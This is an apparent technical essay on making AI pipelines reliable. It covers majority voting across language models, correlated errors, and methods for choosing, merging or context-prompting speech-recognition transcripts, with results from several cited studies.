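Voting removes only independent errors. When half of the errors have a common cause, adding units cannot bring the error rate below 5%.

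Language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

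A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that any method that outputs one of the models' answers must fail when all the answers are wrong. This is the same kind of limit as the N-best oracle. In a set of competition mathematics problems, 5.2% were answered incorrectly by all 67 models tested, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that pairwise correlations can underestimate how often all the models fail together.

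### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when a task consists of small steps and the errors in each step are mostly random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

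Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned one move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call. The prompt left out the long history of earlier moves, which could have confused the model.

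For each move, the program collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

At p = 99.9%, a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves without an error. Without voting, the chance is practically zero. At p = 99%, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance, but a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

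The program also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, while shorter ones were wrong about 0.1% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues had first used a program that repaired badly formatted answers, but found that discarding them left fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. With all these measures, MAKER completed the puzzle without error.

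One step needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published for this step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and proposed an illegal move. These answers passed the format check because they gave the move as three numbers and listed each of the 20 disks exactly once. A program that checked the puzzle's rules would have rejected them, but MAKER relied on the vote instead.

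#### What the method assumes

MAKER needs a task already divided into small steps, with a known strategy and answers that a program can compare exactly. An ordinary program can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so the experiment tested reliable execution, not the ability to find a solution. The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one at every step, and repeated answers must not share mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini met this last condition well, since in two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times.

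The assumption fails in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of colored pieces by sliding and jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Voting makes errors on those hard moves more likely. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and otherwise goes to a single wrong answer, the right answer is first to a three-vote lead 23% of the time and first to a ten-vote lead less than 2% of the time.

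With 13 pieces of each color, the solution has only 195 moves, yet OpenAI's o4-mini could not complete it by voting on single moves. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves at a time whenever its single-move answers disagreed. The program ran these predictions from both the current and the previous position and voted on the move they shared. This raised the success rate to 76%. Planning ahead can expose a mistake because a wrong move may lead to a contradiction later. Splitting a task into isolated steps removes context that confuses a model, but it also removes context the model needs to correct itself.

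A spoken command is closer to a hard step than to a typical Tower of Hanoi move. If the recogniser transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen", asking the same language model for the number ten times will probably give "fifteen" each time, because all ten votes depend on the same faulty transcript.

### Choosing or merging transcripts

*RECOVER* looks for independent evidence in several transcripts of the same recording. In the main experiments, Whisper transcribed each recording five times with different amounts of randomness. A program then searched a list of known names for up to 200 that resembled words in the transcripts, and GPT-4o proposed replacements from these. The program rejected any replacement that was not on the list or was spelled too differently from the original. Finally, GPT-4o reviewed the remaining edits with all five transcripts available.

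The system can combine the five transcripts in several ways before it corrects the names. The table compares these methods on noisy air-traffic control recordings, where the names are aircraft callsigns.

| Starting transcript for name correction | WER | Error rate on callsign words |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.8% | 42.0% |
| Whisper's standard transcript | 39.1% | 37.4% |
| The one with the most listed names | 40.0% | 35.0% |
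| All five merged by word-level voting | 40.5% | 36.9% |
| The one that GPT-4o chose | 33.7% | 34.6% |

Every method corrected some callsigns, but only having GPT-4o choose a transcript also lowered the overall WER. *RECOVER* attributes the higher WER from merging to inserted words. A merged sentence can contain a combination of words that was in none of the transcripts. Choosing a whole transcript avoids this and lets GPT-4o reject a bad one. Merging can't be the only problem, because correcting Whisper's standard transcript also raised the WER. Choosing by counting names worked poorly, perhaps because it favors transcripts with invented callsigns.

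Merging did much better when the transcripts came from different recognisers. On company earnings calls, merging five samples from Whisper gave a WER of 12.3% and an error rate on names of 9.6%. Merging one transcript from each of five recognisers gave 9.2% and 7.4%, better on both measures than having GPT-4o choose among the same five. Some of the gain came from adding better recognisers, one of which had a WER of 9.1% by itself. But that recogniser got 23.0% of the words in names wrong, so the others must have supplied many of the correct names.

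The strict limits on editing in *RECOVER* left slightly more errors in names but led to far fewer changes overall. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini and the same retrieved names, a plain request to correct the transcript left an error rate of 10.6% in names, compared with 11.4% for *RECOVER*. But the plain request changed 5.85% of all words and word pieces, compared with 0.21% for *RECOVER*, although names made up only 1.75% of the words. It also added 1,502 deletions, compared with 396 for *RECOVER*.

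An incomplete list reduces the benefit without making the transcript much worse. When the researchers removed three quarters of the names, name errors fell by 8% instead of 28%, and the overall WER hardly changed. The list can't prevent every wrong edit, because a listed name passes the check even if the speaker said a different one. With GPT-4o, the share of names in the corrected earnings calls that were right fell from 92.7% to 89.8%.

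#### Merging with a language model

*Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* compares its fine-tuned Llama model (the "text model" in the table below) with word-level voting among the three recognisers and with a fine-tuned speech LLM that also received the recording. The table shows the WER on five of the eleven test sets.

| Speech | Best single recogniser | Vote | Text model | Speech LLM |
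|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical call center | 12.0% | 12.9% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| Insurance calls | 13.5% | 13.8% | 11.2% | 9.5% |
| Mixed topics | 13.3% | 13.0% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| Audiobooks, clear | 1.7% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

Voting beat the best single recogniser on only three of the eleven sets, while the text model beat it on eight and the speech LLM on nine. The speech LLM had two advantages over the text model, access to the recording and a much larger base model. Both models gained most on calls like those used to train them.

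On audiobooks, every merging method produced worse transcripts than the best single recogniser, NVIDIA's Parakeet, which was trained on recordings from the same collection. If one recogniser is much more accurate than the others, they can outvote it when it is right. But to use the best recogniser alone, an engineer must know in advance how accurate it is on that kind of speech.

### Supplying context before recognition

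A pipeline can also send information back to an earlier stage. *Enhancing ASR Performance Through LLM-Driven Context Generation* (Ron, Gilboa and Dubnov, 2026) tested this on 421 clips of basketball commentary. In these clips, Whisper wrote "picker roll" for "pick and roll" and "the pass to 80" for "the pass to A.D.", where "A.D." is a player's nickname.

The system used GPT-4o to identify the topic, likely player names and technical terms in Whisper's first transcript. It matched the names against team rosters and the terms against a glossary, discarded doubtful ones and put the rest into a short sentence. Whisper then transcribed the recording again with this sentence as its prompt, which made it more likely to choose the listed words where they fitted the sound.

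| Method | WER | Clips improved | Clips made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transcript | 21.7% | | |
| GPT-4o corrects the transcript | 21.7% | 81 | 82 |
| Second pass with the topic only | 23.8% | 88 | 109 |
| Second pass with topic and names | 21.0% | 155 | 87 |
| Second pass with filtered names and terms | 18.0% | 169 | 30 |

The full system reduced the WER by 17%, while correcting transcripts after recognition worsened as many as it improved. The second pass had the recording, so it could recover sounds missing from the first transcript. The comparison somewhat favors the full system, because Ron and colleagues describe giving rosters and a glossary only to the systems that prompted Whisper. In the *RECOVER* tests on earnings calls, correctors removed 11% to 13% of the errors in names without a list of names, and 28% to 33% with one. Some of the 17% may therefore come from the rosters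 rather than the second pass.

The prompt sometimes made Whisper cut sentences short. Ron and colleagues added a check that restored the first transcript if the new one was less than 80% as long. This happened for almost 10% of the clips. A length check can detect missing text, but not an incorrect player name.

### What a language model changes

A conventional program usually accepts only input in a fixed format. If a thermostat's command parser recognizes "heat" but not "feet", it rejects "turn the feet down", and the assistant can ask the user to repeat the request. A language model can infer that the user probably meant "heat", so some errors that would stop a conventional pipeline become harmless.

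This tolerance also means that a wrong command triggers no warning. If the user did mean the foot of an adjustable bed, the wrong command still has a valid action and device, so the next program carries it out. Requiring a strict output format doesn't help, because a format check tests only the command's form, not whether the user asked for it.

Accepting malformed input is most useful when the source can't easily supply a better version, as with an old recording. When the input comes from another language model, Meyerson and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to discard a malformed answer and request a new one. Repairing the format would hide a sign that the content is probably wrong too.

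### Designing a pipeline with a language model

The evidence favors giving later stages the original input along with the processed version, since they can't restore what an earlier stage has discarded. For a voice assistant, this means keeping the recording, or at least several candidate transcripts, until the command is final. Keeping the uncorrected transcript also lets a program return to it when a check fails.

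A language model should be allowed to change only the parts it has some means of getting right. For example, it could replace a misheard device name with one from a list, but it should be more cautious with a temperature. Confidence scores can narrow the permitted edits further, although they miss many errors.

More votes are worth adding when they use new evidence, as a second recogniser often does and a second language model reading the same transcript usually doesn't. Different recognisers may still get the same word wrong if a loud noise covers it, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

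Finally, engineers need to measure whether the user gets the right result, because a single stage's score can be misleading. A noise filter can raise a sound-quality score and still make intents harder to find. Errors inside a pipeline can also be harmless. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of the runs where research agents reached a correct final answer. An engineer who tried to remove every such error might add a stage that does more harm than good.

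Extra stages also take time. The basketball system added 3.3 seconds per clip, and *RECOVER* took 5.6 seconds per segment with GPT-4o-mini. These delays are acceptable for transcribing an earnings call, but someone giving a voice command to turn down the heat could repeat it in less time.
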